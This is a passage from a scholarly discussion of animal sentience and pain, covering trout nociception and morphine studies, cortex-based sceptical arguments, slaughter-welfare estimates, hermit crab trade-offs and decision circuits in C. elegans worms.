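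But Heathwood also allows that people can be unaware of a desire, and so can have pleasure without knowing it. Suppose a hidden smile makes a student favour the taste she is having, while the taste seems the same to her as before. On his theory, the taste has become more pleasant. This is hard to accept if pleasantness is meant to be part of how an experience feels. He could answer that she has misjudged her pleasure, but then her reports would be little evidence for or against the theory.

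An older worry is that Heathwood's theory reverses the usual order of explanation. Most people would say that they want a pleasant sensation because it is pleasant, but on his theory it is pleasant because they want it. He accepts this drawback because the theory explains what pleasures have in common.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers rejects explaining pleasure in terms of desire. He argues that to desire something is to imagine it and respond to the thought with some pleasure, so desire depends on pleasure. He also doubts that anyone can desire what they know they already have. He argues that present pleasure can't be a desire for more of the same either, since people enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting to continue it or start another.

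However, Carruthers doesn't think pleasure always has to be felt. He treats it as the brain's way of representing something as good for the animal, and gives the example of gut signals that carry information about sugar and fat to lower parts of the brain. If he is right, there could be unfelt pleasure as well as unfelt desire, which is why the definition of sentience requires felt valence.

Even Heathwood's theory leaves much the same practical problem in studying animals. An animal that works hard for something probably wants it, but Heathwood's kind of desire is for a sensation the animal is already having, and lever-pressing isn't direct evidence of that desire. Anyone who measures an animal's welfare by its choices therefore needs further reason to think that getting what it chooses feels good.

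## Trout and the dispute over fish pain

A trout can't tell researchers whether an injection did anything for it, as Lamb's volunteers could. Comparing its brain with an adult human's, as doctors can do with a newborn's, doesn't help much either, because a trout has no layered cortex like ours. The case for fish pain therefore rests mainly on behaviour. Since 2003, much of the argument has been about how a few dozen rainbow trout behaved after researchers injected acid into their lips.

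### Nerves that respond to damage

Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, first had to show that trout can detect injuries, since some earlier searches for nociceptors in sharks and rays had found none. They anaesthetised trout and recorded signals from the nerve that serves the face while they pressed the skin, heated it or put acid on it. Of the 58 receptors they found, 22 responded both to pressure and to heat above about 40°C, as many nociceptors in mammals do. Eighteen of those 22 also responded to acetic acid.

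One difference from mammals was in the mix of nociceptive nerve fibres. Most of a mammal's are slow C fibres, which in people carry dull, burning pain, whereas most of the trout's were A-delta fibres, which are faster and in people carry the first sharp pain. Sceptics have argued that these fibres serve escape rather than pain. The difference may be a reason to doubt that trout have lingering pain like that of a burn, but they could still feel pain if they had only the sharp kind.

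The recordings show that trout nerves register injuries, which rules out the simplest reason for denying that trout feel pain. They can't show more than that, because the fish were under anaesthetic at the time.

### Acid and bee venom in the lips

The researchers then injected bee venom, dilute acetic acid or salt water into the lips of three groups of anaesthetised trout. They handled a fourth group in the same way but injected nothing.

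After waking, the trout given venom or acid breathed much faster than the others. They took about three hours to start eating again, while the others took a little over an hour. They also rested on the gravel and rocked from side to side on their front fins, and those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel and the tank walls.

The fish that the researchers only handled show how much of this was due to the anaesthetic and the stress of capture. The fish given salt water were injected in the lips with the same needle and the same amount of liquid, so the puncture and the swelling can't explain the difference either. The difference therefore comes from the effect of the venom or acid on the tissue and nerves.

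### Adding morphine

If the acid worked through nociception, a painkiller should reduce its effects. Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, tested this with 25 trout in five groups. She had trained each fish to swim to a feeding ring when a light came on, which took about ten trials. Before treatment, the fish beat their gill covers about 52 times a minute.

| Treatment | Time until feeding | Gill beats per minute | Rocking per minute | Rubbing per minute |
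|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling, salt water or morphine alone | about 80 min | about 67 | none | none |
| Acid | about 170 min | 93 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Acid and morphine | about 80 min | about 67 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Morphine almost eliminated the rocking and rubbing, and the fish that received it ate as soon as fish that had never been given acid. The morphine-treated fish still had acid in their lips, so the acid can't simply have made their mouths unusable.

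The experiment had only five fish in each group, and the printed morphine dose may be a misprint. It works out at about 180 milligrams for an average 61-gram trout, six times the most that Lamb and colleagues gave an adult human. If the printed dose is right, the morphine might have stopped the rocking by sedating the fish, although the fish given morphine alone swam as much as the others and were no slower to feed.

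The statistics also have problems. The p-value reported for a difference in time spent under cover fits a comparison of four groups rather than five. Some of the test results match those in the first paper, so the two experiments may share data, and it is safer not to count them as independent.

### How far the behaviour goes beyond reflex

Earlier work found that trout and salmon breathe faster after handling, up to a maximum of about 69 gill beats a minute. The rate of 93 seen with the acid is closer to that of a trout swimming as fast as it can, so the acid had an effect that ordinary stress did not. But the lower parts of the brain control breathing automatically, so a faster rate is poor evidence of feeling.

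Sneddon argues that rocking and rubbing are too complex to be simple reflexes. The fish kept them up on and off for up to an hour and a half, and aimed the rubbing at the injured place. That rules out a single twitch set off by the needle, but Pflüger's headless frogs also aimed their movements at the acid and kept wiping for as long as it irritated them.

The delay in feeding is more interesting because it involved a behavior the whole animal had learned. Sneddon compares it to an animal keeping its weight off a sore leg. But the delay might still be due to a simple mechanism that stops a fish from biting when the nerves in its mouth are active.

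That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, *Novel Object Test*. Trout normally keep away from an unfamiliar object, but those given acid did not avoid it in the usual way. Trout given both acid and morphine avoided it much as untreated fish did. The object had nothing to do with a sore lip, so the acid must have affected the fish more generally. Pain may have taken up their attention, but an unfelt signal could also have competed for control of their behaviour, or the acid could have made them generally unwell.

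### The case that fish feel nothing

In *A rebuttal to the paper*, the neuroscientist James Rose called the first study deeply flawed. One of his complaints was that the injections were huge for such small fish. A tenth of a millilitre in a 61-gram trout is equivalent by weight to about 115 millilitres in a 70-kilogram person. Rose found it remarkable that the fish reacted so little and were ready to feed within three hours. He also pointed out that anglers sometimes catch the same fish twice within minutes, and that trout eat crayfish and spiny fish.

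The complaint about volume fails because the fish injected with salt water received just as much liquid. The acid was only 0.1%, about a fiftieth the strength of vinegar, so recovery within three hours doesn't seem so remarkable. The point about anglers is fair, though a hungry animal may take food even if eating hurts.

Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, reviews behavioural evidence that fish without a forebrain still flee from nets and electric shocks about as well as other fish. Many also learn that a light means a shock is coming, though more slowly. Key concludes that parts of the brain below the forebrain produce the escape, and that feeling plays no part in it.

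He adds that levels of the stress hormone cortisol don't correspond to how harmful a stimulus is, and that fish will swim steadily against a current after losing part or all of the tail fin. He argues that they should rest the fin if pain exists to protect injuries. This is weak evidence against lasting pain, because a fish that stops swimming in a current gets swept away, and people walk on injured feet when they have to. Walters (2018), in *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, notes that nobody had reported a controlled study of how fish behave after relatively severe injuries.

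Key's objection to the morphine result is stronger. Like the fentanyl given to newborns, morphine may simply have blocked signals in the spinal cord or lower brain, and researchers don't know where it acted in the trout. Walters adds that we call a drug a painkiller because people say it relieves their pain, and that morphine also affects breathing, the gut and inflammation.

Other sceptics think the results are unreliable. In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes*, Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) dispute both the interpretation of these experiments and how well they replicate. They want regulators to use only scientifically validated welfare measures. In the best-known failure to replicate, Newby and Stevens (2008) reported that trout injected with much stronger acid did not rock, rub their lips or put off eating. The two laboratories worked under different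 conditions, so this doesn't refute the original finding. But if the behaviour depends on details of the set-up that nobody fully understands, it is risky to draw broad conclusions from two groups of five fish.

Sneddon writes in the 2022 article *The impact of nociception and pain* that it is "now largely accepted that fish experience pain", but the published debate looks less settled. When Key restated his case in the journal *Animal Sentience* in 2016, it drew 43 responses, and 83% of them took no firm position on whether fish can feel pain.

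Sneddon also appeals to the official definition of human pain, which since 2020 has included unpleasant experiences "resembling" those that come with tissue damage. She infers that an animal whose behaviour and physiology resemble those of pain should count as being in pain. But the definition requires an experience that resembles pain, and Key and Rose dispute whether trout have any experiences.

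### Does pain need a cortex?

Behind the sceptics' doubts about each experiment is a general argument that would make the details unimportant. As Key summarises it, Rose's version goes roughly like this:

1. In humans, awareness of a sensation depends on the cerebral cortex.
2. Fish have no cerebral cortex and nothing equivalent to one.
3. So fish cannot feel pain, whatever they do.

There is good evidence that humans need the cortex for conscious sensation. People with certain injuries to it lose conscious sight or touch, even though lower parts of their nervous system still respond. But it doesn't follow that every animal needs a cortex to feel, just as fish don't need lungs to get oxygen because they have gills.

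Mason and Lavery (2022) point out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that early versions of the argument relied on the six layers of the mammalian cortex. Reptiles have only three layers, and birds have no layered cortex. If pain required six layers, a crow or a chicken could not feel pain. Sneddon had made a similar objection to Rose in 2003.

Key's version avoids this consequence. He holds that birds, like mammals, have the kind of circuitry that feeling requires, and that fish do not. This is more plausible but harder to defend, because it concedes that a brain built differently from ours can perform the function that feeling requires. The sceptic then has to say what that function is and show that no part of a fish's brain performs it. Fish do have a region, the dorsal pallium, that shares an evolutionary origin with our cortex. One team recorded activity in the forebrains of salmon after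 giving their tails an electric shock, but Key notes that they didn't establish which part of the forebrain it came from, and that the activity wouldn't have shown pain wherever it came from.

Key and a colleague, Brown, later proposed working out the sequence of neural steps that produces feeling, then looking for circuits in other species that could carry it out. Mason and Lavery think this is sensible but very difficult, since nobody agrees what the sequence is in humans. Even if researchers established that a certain property of the human brain is enough for consciousness, they would still not know whether a brain with 90% of that property is conscious.

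So the cortex argument can't show that fish feel nothing, but it does weaken the argument from anatomy, which Singer used for other mammals, when it is applied to fish. Fish are vertebrates, and their brains share the basic plan of ours, but they differ from ours most in the cortex, which seems to matter most for our own pain.

### Markers that an unconscious system would pass

Mason and Lavery treat fish as sentient in their own work but don't think anyone has shown that they are. They suggest checking every proposed marker of pain against four kinds of system that presumably feel nothing, abbreviated as S.P.U.D.: spines cut off from the brain, plants and protozoa (single-celled organisms), unaware humans, and decerebrate mammals and birds (those that have lost all or most of the forebrain). Unaware humans include people who are asleep or under anaesthetic, and people responding to things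 they say they can't see.

Mason and Lavery say that if any of these can produce a response, the response does not require sentience and shouldn't count as evidence of it, which rules out most of the usual markers.

| Marker | An apparently unconscious system that shows it |
|---|---|
| Tending a wound or trying to escape | Decerebrate rats turn towards an injury, lick and bite it, and try to get away |
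| Responding less after a painkiller | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with a severed spinal cord, and the anaesthetic lidocaine weakens a mimosa plant's response to a lit match |
| Learning that one event predicts another | Decerebrate cats learn which of two tones comes before a shock, and relearn when the tones swap |
| Learning this across a gap in time | Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people both do it |
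| Adjusting an existing response to avoid harm | Decerebrate rats on a slope learn not to turn uphill when turning brings a shock |

Severed spinal cords also pass the last of these, as the rats that learned to hold up a leg showed. The trout's rubbing, its response to morphine, and the ability of many fish to learn to leave a chamber before a shock all fail the check. Mason and Lavery don't think combining such findings helps. They write that a fish could show all these responses and still not be sentient.

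This criticism applies to lists of criteria like the one Sneddon and three colleagues published in 2014. That list has 17 items, including nociceptors, rubbing and reduced responses after painkillers. Walters thinks it is a reasonable start but that some items are much more informative than others. Nociceptors and physiological reactions show only nociception. He gives more weight to signs that an animal is motivated to end or avoid its state, and says that more of this evidence is needed for fish.

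### Is a marker that fails really worthless?

Mason and Lavery's check is useful for questioning estimates of how likely a behaviour is if the animal feels nothing, which is one of the probabilities used in Bayes's rule. But the check shows only that this probability is above zero. The behaviour would be worthless as evidence of feeling only if unfeeling animals showed it as often as feeling ones. A doctor treats a cough as some evidence of a chest infection, even though dust can make a healthy person cough.

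Mason and Lavery could reply that the failures are too widespread for such comparisons to help. This is persuasive for withdrawing from harm, which almost every living thing does, but less so for responses that only decerebrate mammals show. A decerebrate rat keeps a lot of complex machinery that evolved in an animal with a forebrain, and what that machinery can do without feeling may not tell us much about how a fish produces the same response.

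One of Key's examples is that rats lick and shake a paw injected with formalin, even when they are decerebrate. Morphine reduces the licking in ordinary rats, but in 1992 Matthies and Franklin found that it had no such effect in decerebrate rats. So although morphine can weaken a quick tail reflex without a forebrain, its effect on this longer response seems to need one.

The trout's reaction to acid lasted for more than an hour and looks more like the response to formalin than a tail flick. If morphine worked on trout as it works on the formalin response in rats, its effect would be better evidence than Mason and Lavery allow, but nobody has shown that it works the same way. An obvious test would be to give acid and morphine to trout without forebrains, though anyone who thinks fish may be sentient will have ethical doubts about it.

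The more basic weakness is that we have to know which systems are unconscious before we can use them to disqualify a marker of pain. Mason and Lavery openly assume that consciousness needs a nervous system, that an animal with a brain needs it to feel, that mammals and birds need their cerebrum (the largest part of the forebrain), and that people who report no awareness really have none. Few scientists would object to the first assumption, which rules out plants. The assumption about the cerebrum is less secure. If the lower brain can produce some crude kind of pain, a rat without its cerebrum may be in pain when it licks its paw, and the check would wrongly reject paw-licking as a marker.

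The assumption about decerebrate mammals also relies on much the same human evidence as the cortex argument. But Mason and Lavery apply it only to mammals and birds, and don't infer that an animal that never had a cerebrum like ours must be unconscious. Key's fish without forebrains therefore aren't on their list. Those fish would show that escape needs no feeling only if all feeling in fish depends on the forebrain, and we don't know that it does.

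### Tests that might do better

Mason and Lavery recommend looking for abilities that none of these systems seems to have. One is learning an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, from its pleasant or unpleasant results. Some fish have learned such actions. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival. In one experiment, goldfish jumped a hurdle to change a pattern of lights that warned of a shock into one that signaled safety.

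If learning of this kind requires the reward or punishment to feel like something, these fish are sentient, but nobody knows yet whether it does. Mason and Lavery propose testing whether people can learn a new action from rewards too faint or brief to notice, without being told what to do. Success would rule out this kind of learning as a marker of sentience, while failure would support using it as one.

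Another approach is to train animals to report their own states. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety and a different lever without it. These rats chose the "drug" lever when they met a cat, and drugs that reduce anxiety stopped them from choosing it. Other rats learned to press a lever when they had an alcohol hangover, and then pressed it when researchers shifted their day by eight hours to mimic jet lag. It is hard to see what these situations share unless the rat is responding to something like its mood.

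The rats might still be responding to a bodily state they don't feel, in something like blindsight. Mason and Lavery suggest requiring over 90% accuracy, since people seem to manage 60 or 70% at best when responding to stimuli they aren't aware of. They would also penalize mistakes and let the animal decline to answer. These changes would make lucky guessing an unlikely explanation, but they wouldn't rule out a reliable signal that the rats don't feel.

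They also recommend tests of working memory, since people with blindsight can avoid an obstacle when they reach immediately but not when they have to wait two seconds. Most such tests use neutral pictures or sounds, so passing them would suggest perception, not pain. The same is true of the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its body. Cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones, pass it. Mason and Lavery take this as strong evidence that the wrasse are aware of what they see, which would be evidence of sentience only in the wide sense. To test for pain, they suggest giving a fish two marks, one uncomfortable, and seeing whether it later reacts differently to a harmless copy of each.

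Walters would put more weight on a test of relief, in which researchers give an injured animal a painkiller in a particular place and see whether it returns there after the drug has worn off. Zebrafish given an irritant reportedly spent more time in a chamber containing lidocaine, but Walters notes that the drug was in the water while they chose and might have made it harder for them to leave. Testing the animal after the drug has worn off avoids this problem. Mason and Lavery would still object that an animal can learn to associate a place with reduced nociception without feeling anything.

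### Ten minutes in air

Some trout farms and processors kill fish by leaving them to suffocate in air or on ice. *Farmed fish welfare during slaughter in Italy* found that electric stunning was the most common method for trout there, followed by a blow to the head, but that suffocation continued in some places. Even short spells out of water do physical harm. The review *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* reports that 88% of trout survived for 12 hours after exhausting exercise, but only 28% did if they then spent a minute in air.

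Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Quantifying the welfare impact of air asphyxia in rainbow trout slaughter* that suffocation causes each trout about 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain, with a range of 1.9 to 21.7 minutes. The Independent's *Some fish feel excruciating pain for up to 20 minutes after catch* overstated this as 2 to 20 minutes of excruciating pain.

The method, called the Welfare Footprint Framework, divides an ordeal into stages. Researchers estimate how long each stage lasts and how likely the pain is to be at each of several levels of intensity. If a stage lasts four minutes and they think there is a 25% chance that the pain is severe, the stage adds one minute to the total for severe pain. The evidence for these estimates comes from published work on behaviour, the nervous system and the effects of drugs.

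Sneddon co-wrote the study, and much of its evidence is of the kind that Mason and Lavery reject. Struggling may be poor evidence that fish feel anything, but if they do feel, how hard and how long they struggle may still be a reasonable guide to how bad it is. The estimate of how bad it is for trout is based on the assumption that they feel. The low end of its range is well above zero, so it doesn't include the possibility that they feel nothing.

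Someone who has doubts can include them by multiplying:

expected minutes = 10 × P(trout feel pain)

At a probability of 50%, this gives five minutes per fish, and at 10% it gives one minute. For a farm that kills a million trout, even the lower figure adds up to nearly two years of pain.

The multiplication assumes that the 10-minute figure would be right if trout do feel pain, but that figure is uncertain too. How long the pain would last depends on when the fish loses consciousness, and according to the Italian survey, the signs workers mainly use to judge this, breathing and coordinated movement, aren't well validated. Intensity is even harder to estimate, because nobody has an independent way to tell whether a suffocating trout's pain, if it has any, is mild or terrible.

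These doubts matter to governments, such as England's, that are considering rules on the slaughter of farmed fish. Schuck-Paim and colleagues say that a blow to the head stuns trout reliably but is difficult to put into practice. Diggles and colleagues want validated evidence before the law requires such measures. Mason and Lavery would protect fish now, because they think wrongly ignoring so much pain would be worse than taking needless precautions. For practices that could cause extreme pain, they suggest asking whether we are sure that the animal is not sentient, and we are clearly not sure of this for trout.

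## Hermit crabs and nematode worms that weigh harm against reward

Acid in a trout's lip may be enough to explain why the trout rubs its lip on gravel. But harm alone is a poorer explanation if an animal's response also depends on what it would lose by escaping. This is why motivational trade-offs, such as putting up with more harm for a larger reward, are treated as evidence of sentience. Barr and Elwood (2024) argue in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* that a pure reflex should be the same in a hungry animal as in a full one, even with food nearby. If hunger changes the response, something in the animal must be combining the need for food with the need to avoid harm.

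But an animal might weigh two needs against each other without feeling either. A nematode worm with only 302 nerve cells can weigh two needs, and researchers know a good deal about which cells it uses to do so.

### Thirsty rats in a cold tunnel

In the 1980s and 1990s, the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues studied how animals choose between things as different as warmth and food. The philosophers Brown and Birch (2025) describe the experiments in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* In an early experiment, rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach their food made the trip less often and ate more each time.

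Later, Balasko and Cabanac kept rats short of water and made them cross a tunnel to get a drink. They varied the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin in the drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness. The pattern was regular enough to predict how much a rat would drink at untested combinations of temperature and sweetness.

In much earlier experiments with food and electric shocks, one motive stopped affecting behavior once the other was strong enough. That could happen if one need simply switched the other off. The thirsty rats, however, seemed to be weighing cold against sweetness, since both continued to affect their behavior.

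To weigh cold against sweetness, which have nothing obvious in common, an animal needs a scale on which to compare them. Cabanac (1992) proposed in *Pleasure the common currency* that this scale is how pleasant or unpleasant things feel. On this account, the cold felt bad to the rats, the sweet drink felt good, and they carried on for as long as the experience felt good on balance. Cabanac and his colleagues also pointed out that certain kinds of electrical brain stimulation don't satiate animals the way food does. This suggests that the brain has a general reward signal as well as signals that particular needs have been met.

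If Cabanac is right, trade-offs are evidence of sentience because felt valence makes them possible. But the way he measured pleasure makes this hard to test. He asked people to rate their pleasure, but measured an animal's pleasure by what it chose. If choice is the measure, any animal that chooses consistently will seem to be maximising its pleasure, even if it feels none.

Other researchers accept that there is a common currency but disagree about what it is. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes a striking variety of proposals, of which pleasure and pain are only one. A brain could rank its options by a number representing their value, much as the learning rule with two stored numbers did, without the number being felt.

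### Shocks inside a shell

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell, which it carries for protection. It normally leaves the shell only if another is available or in an emergency, such as when the shell is buried in sand or a rival has beaten the crab in a fight. Robert Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, used this reluctance to leave to test whether crabs respond to shocks by reflex.

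In the first experiment, Elwood and a colleague, Appel, wired shells to shock the crabs' abdomens. Some crabs were in flat periwinkle shells, which the species prefers, and others were in less popular top shells. The researchers gave one-second shocks of increasing strength, two seconds apart, until most of the crabs had got out. In *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of such experiments, Elwood (2025) reports that crabs left the top shells at an average of 14.99 volts and the periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts, about 18% higher.

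The crabs' first visible response was to withdraw or "shrug", and the kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which they did this. Another review, *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood, 2025), treats the shrug as a probable reflex and leaving the shell as a decision. The shrug results also help to rule out the possibility that top shells delivered the shocks more effectively, because crabs in those shells should then have shrugged at lower voltages too.

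Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, then gave some crabs ten shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Most crabs stayed in their shells. Only shocked crabs left, and more of them left the less preferred kind of shell. Twenty seconds after the last shock, the researchers offered the remaining crabs a new shell of the same species. Shocked crabs reached it sooner, felt it over less with their claws, and were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs. In a later experiment, shocked crabs still inspected a new shell less thoroughly a day after the shocks.

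Elwood thinks the shocks made the crabs value their old shells less. The change can't be a reflex, since the shocks had stopped, and the crabs hadn't had a chance to learn that changing shells would help. But a lasting effect isn't by itself a sign of feeling, since shocks also have lasting effects on a rat's severed spinal cord. The more interesting result is that the shocks changed how the crabs dealt with a different object that had never hurt them.

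### The smell of a predator

In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) put crabs in water that smelled of a predator, smelled of a harmless animal, or had no added odour. They gave each crab a shock of 1 volt and added a volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the voltage reached 25.

| Odour in the water | Crabs that left their shells |
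|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Non-predator | 80% |
| Predator | 41% |

A crab outside its shell is easy prey, so it makes sense for it to put up with more to stay inside when a predator may be nearby. But a strong dose of the non-predator odour also kept crabs in their shells. Some of the effect may come from strong smells in general, though a crab might benefit from treating any strong, unfamiliar smell as a warning.

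The voltages at which crabs left their shells fit a common currency less well. Crabs that smelled a predator were less likely to leave, but those that did leave did so at voltages no different from those in the other groups. If crabs weighed shock against danger on a smooth scale, the ones that left should have tolerated higher voltages first. Instead, the odour seems to have kept some crabs in their shells altogether and had little effect on the rest. Brown and Birch say that crabs need a higher voltage to make them leave when they smell a predator, but this is true only in the sense that more of them were still inside at 25 volts. The experiment may have missed a small difference, but the result looks more like one motive switching another off than like the gradual trade-off in Cabanac's rats.

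### Shore crabs, bright light and memory

Elwood's review of shelter experiments also covers shore crabs, which hide under rocks at low tide. In a brightly lit tank, they quickly enter a dark shelter and normally stay there. Barr and Elwood gave some of them a 6-volt or 12-volt shock when they entered, and made the light outside either dim or about eleven times brighter. By the last five trials, crabs were more willing to enter when the light was bright and the shock was weak.

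A crab outside the shelter wasn't being shocked when it made this choice, so it had to use what had happened on earlier trials. This makes the behaviour harder to explain as a reaction to the shock itself. Crabs showed no clear trade-off when deciding whether to leave the shelter, but only six of those given 12 volts ever left, which is too few to tell whether there was one.

In another experiment the tank had two shelters, one of which gave a 10-volt shock every five seconds. In the first five trials, 50–60% of crabs left that shelter after entering it, and in the next five more than 80% did. After one bad experience, crabs usually went back to the same shelter, but on the trial after that they were more likely to try the other. When a barrier let them reach only one shelter at a time, they didn't seem to tell the safe one from the dangerous one, and became less willing to enter either.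 The crabs' learning may therefore have been fairly crude.

Crayfish that have received shocks outside a shelter spend more time in dark places than other crayfish, so shocks don't simply make crustaceans avoid the dark. The effect takes about an hour to wear off. Amphipods, small shrimp-like crustaceans, behave in much the same way, and anti-anxiety drugs used by people reduce the effect in both. Shocked shore crabs seem to be avoiding a particular place, though they will go back to it if they find no other way to hide.

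Elwood concludes that crustaceans make flexible decisions, which he calls consistent with pain but not proof of it. He is surely right that the behaviour isn't all reflex. But his contrast between reflex and pain is weak, because an animal could also make a decision without feeling anything. Simple responses can take an animal's other needs into account too. Grill and Norgren's rats swallowed tastes when hungry that they rejected when full, even though their forebrains could no longer communicate with the rest of the brain.

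Tests of painkillers haven't supported the claim that crabs feel pain. Morphine made shore crabs move around less, but it didn't reduce their response to shocks or to acid injected into a leg. Elwood replies that crabs might control pain by some other chemical route. He also admits that people would have counted a positive result as evidence of pain. If so, by Bayes's rule, the negative result is at least slight evidence against it.

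### A worm that makes the same sort of choice

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long. In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) put ten worms at a time inside a ring of concentrated fructose, a sugar that can kill them by drawing water out of their bodies. They placed two drops of diacetyl, which smells like food to a worm, outside the ring and counted how many worms crossed it within 15 minutes.

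| Fructose ring | Food odour | Time without food | Worms that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 molar | No | None | About 30% |
| 2 molar | Yes | None | About 80% |
| 3 molar | Yes | None | Almost none |
| 3 molar | Yes | One hour | About 50% |

Weaker odours had smaller effects, and worms that had gone five hours without food were even more likely to cross. Worms without the receptor for diacetyl were no more likely to cross when the odour was present. The worms therefore accept more danger when the signs of food are stronger, and more still when they are hungry. A description of this behaviour alone would closely resemble one of the hermit crabs or the thirsty rats.

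Unlike with the crabs, researchers can say in some detail how the worms do it:

1. A pair of nerve cells called AWA responds to the food odour, and a pair called ASH responds to the fructose.
2. Both pairs send signals, through other cells, to a pair called RIM. The odour makes RIM less active and the fructose makes it more active.
3. When RIM is active enough, it releases a chemical called tyramine. This spreads to ASH and makes it more sensitive to fructose.
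4. ASH drives the cells that make the worm back up and turn, so a more sensitive ASH makes the worm more likely to retreat.
5. Hunger quiets RIM. Less tyramine reaches ASH, and the worm is more likely to keep going.

To test this explanation, Ghosh and colleagues put tyramine on the dish, and worms that had gone an hour without food behaved as if they had just eaten. When they silenced RIM in fed worms, about half crossed the stronger ring, as hungry worms do. An hour without food then made no further difference.

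A simple rule captures the main idea:

go forward if odour − w × barrier > 0

Here w is how much weight the barrier gets, which corresponds roughly to how sensitive ASH is. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Worm | Odour | Barrier | w | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Turns back |
| Hungry | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Crosses |
| Fed, with a stronger odour | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Crosses |
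| Hungry, with a stronger barrier | 3 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Turns back |

The behaviour of real worms is more complicated. Ghosh and colleagues' computer model could reproduce it only if tyramine built up over several minutes, starting after RIM's activity had passed a threshold. Worms in the same situation also don't all do the same thing. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* describes how gut infections can cancel the effect of hunger, so hunger isn't the only bodily state that matters.

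The rule puts a smell and the danger of drying out on a single scale. Cabanac thought an animal needs pleasure to do this, but if the worm feels nothing, then such different things can be compared without feeling.

### Does the worm disqualify the marker?

Some researchers think the worm shows that an animal can make trade-offs without consciousness. Others are more inclined to credit the worm with a richer mental life. One team found that worms speed up and ignore food for a while after an electric shock, and called this a form of emotion similar to fear. When people argued about headless frogs, William James complained about the same choice between crediting the animal with a mind and discounting its behaviour as evidence of one.

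Brown and Birch say it would be wrong to drop a test of sentience just because *C. elegans* passes it, since nobody can be sure that the worm feels nothing. The same worry applies to Mason and Lavery's check against unconscious systems. It is greater for worms than for people under anaesthetic, because human reports suggest that anaesthetised people feel nothing, and worms can't report what they feel.

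They put more weight on how the worm does it. Some of its choices need only three nerve cells, two that sense something and one that adds up their signals. Nothing in the circuit seems to represent food or the world around the worm. Diacetyl isn't food, but it attracts the worm directly, and there is no sign that the worm distinguishes the smell from what the smell usually means. Having so few cells also has a cost. The worm relies on just two pairs to steer it towards airborne smells, and when odours interfere with each other inside a cell, its preferences can become inconsistent, as *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes. (Other animals make inconsistent choices too.)

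Explaining a behaviour in terms of nerve cells isn't enough to show that nothing is felt. Scientists may one day trace every cell involved when a cook touches a hot stove, and the burn will still hurt. The argument against feeling in the worm has to be that this particular circuit is too simple. It doesn't broadcast information to many different systems, as global workspace theory requires, or represent the worm's own states, as higher-order theories require. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it is only as good as our theories of consciousness.

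The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine also doubts that trade-offs in themselves are evidence of sentience. She would look for trade-offs that involve a kind of spatial learning, in which an animal learns what to expect in different places. By this test, the shore crabs' choice of shelter would be better evidence than a worm's reaction to a smell. However, Brown and Birch note that *C. elegans* may also be capable of a form of spatial learning. A criterion set just beyond what a simple system can do may have to be revised, as happened when researchers found that spinal cords could learn.

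### What connects weighing with feeling

The argument has a gap even without the worm. People who use trade-offs as a marker usually say that trade-offs can't be mere reflexes and must involve central processing in the brain. Brown and Birch agree that pain very plausibly requires central processing. But much of what a brain does centrally isn't felt, including the earliest stages of vision and the cerebellum's control of posture. So finding central processing in an animal can raise the probability that it feels pain and still leave that probability low.

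Trade-offs do refute an older, cruder view of insects as reflex machines. The usual example was a digger wasp that supposedly repeats the same routine over and over if someone keeps moving the cricket it is bringing to its nest. These wasps turned out to be more flexible than the story suggests, and bees that weigh heat against sugar are hard to explain as reflex machines. Refuting this view removes a bad argument against insect pain, but it doesn't give us a good reason to think insects feel pain.

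Brown and Birch identify two kinds of evidence that would help. If species that make trade-offs also tended to show other markers, such as learning that one event follows another after a gap, all of these might depend on a single capacity. Nobody knows whether they do. It would also help to know whether people can make trade-offs just as well when they aren't conscious of what they are weighing. Vision researchers have studied this kind of question for decades, but it isn't clear that anyone has studied it for trade-offs.

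The closest evidence that people make such trade-offs unconsciously may be Winkielman and colleagues' finding that faces thirsty students didn't consciously see changed how much they would pay for a drink. Deciding what to pay means weighing money against the drink, but the students knew about the money and could taste the drink, so they may still have relied on conscious feelings to weigh them. A better test would hide the harm itself and measure whether people gave up money to avoid it, though a harm too faint to notice may also be too faint to matter. Researchers also disagree about whether unconscious pleasure and displeasure exist, so they have no agreed way to tell when an experiment has produced either.

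### When pain gets in the way

Cabanac's theory assumes that feelings help an animal compare its options. Brown has argued that pain often makes this harder, because it seizes our attention and makes it difficult to think about anything else, including how to stop the pain. In experiments, people in pain are worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at noticing when a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters before. They also take more risks and become more impatient for rewards. Brown and Birch ask whether someone considering an operation would decide better while in pain or while knowing about the problem only from a scan.

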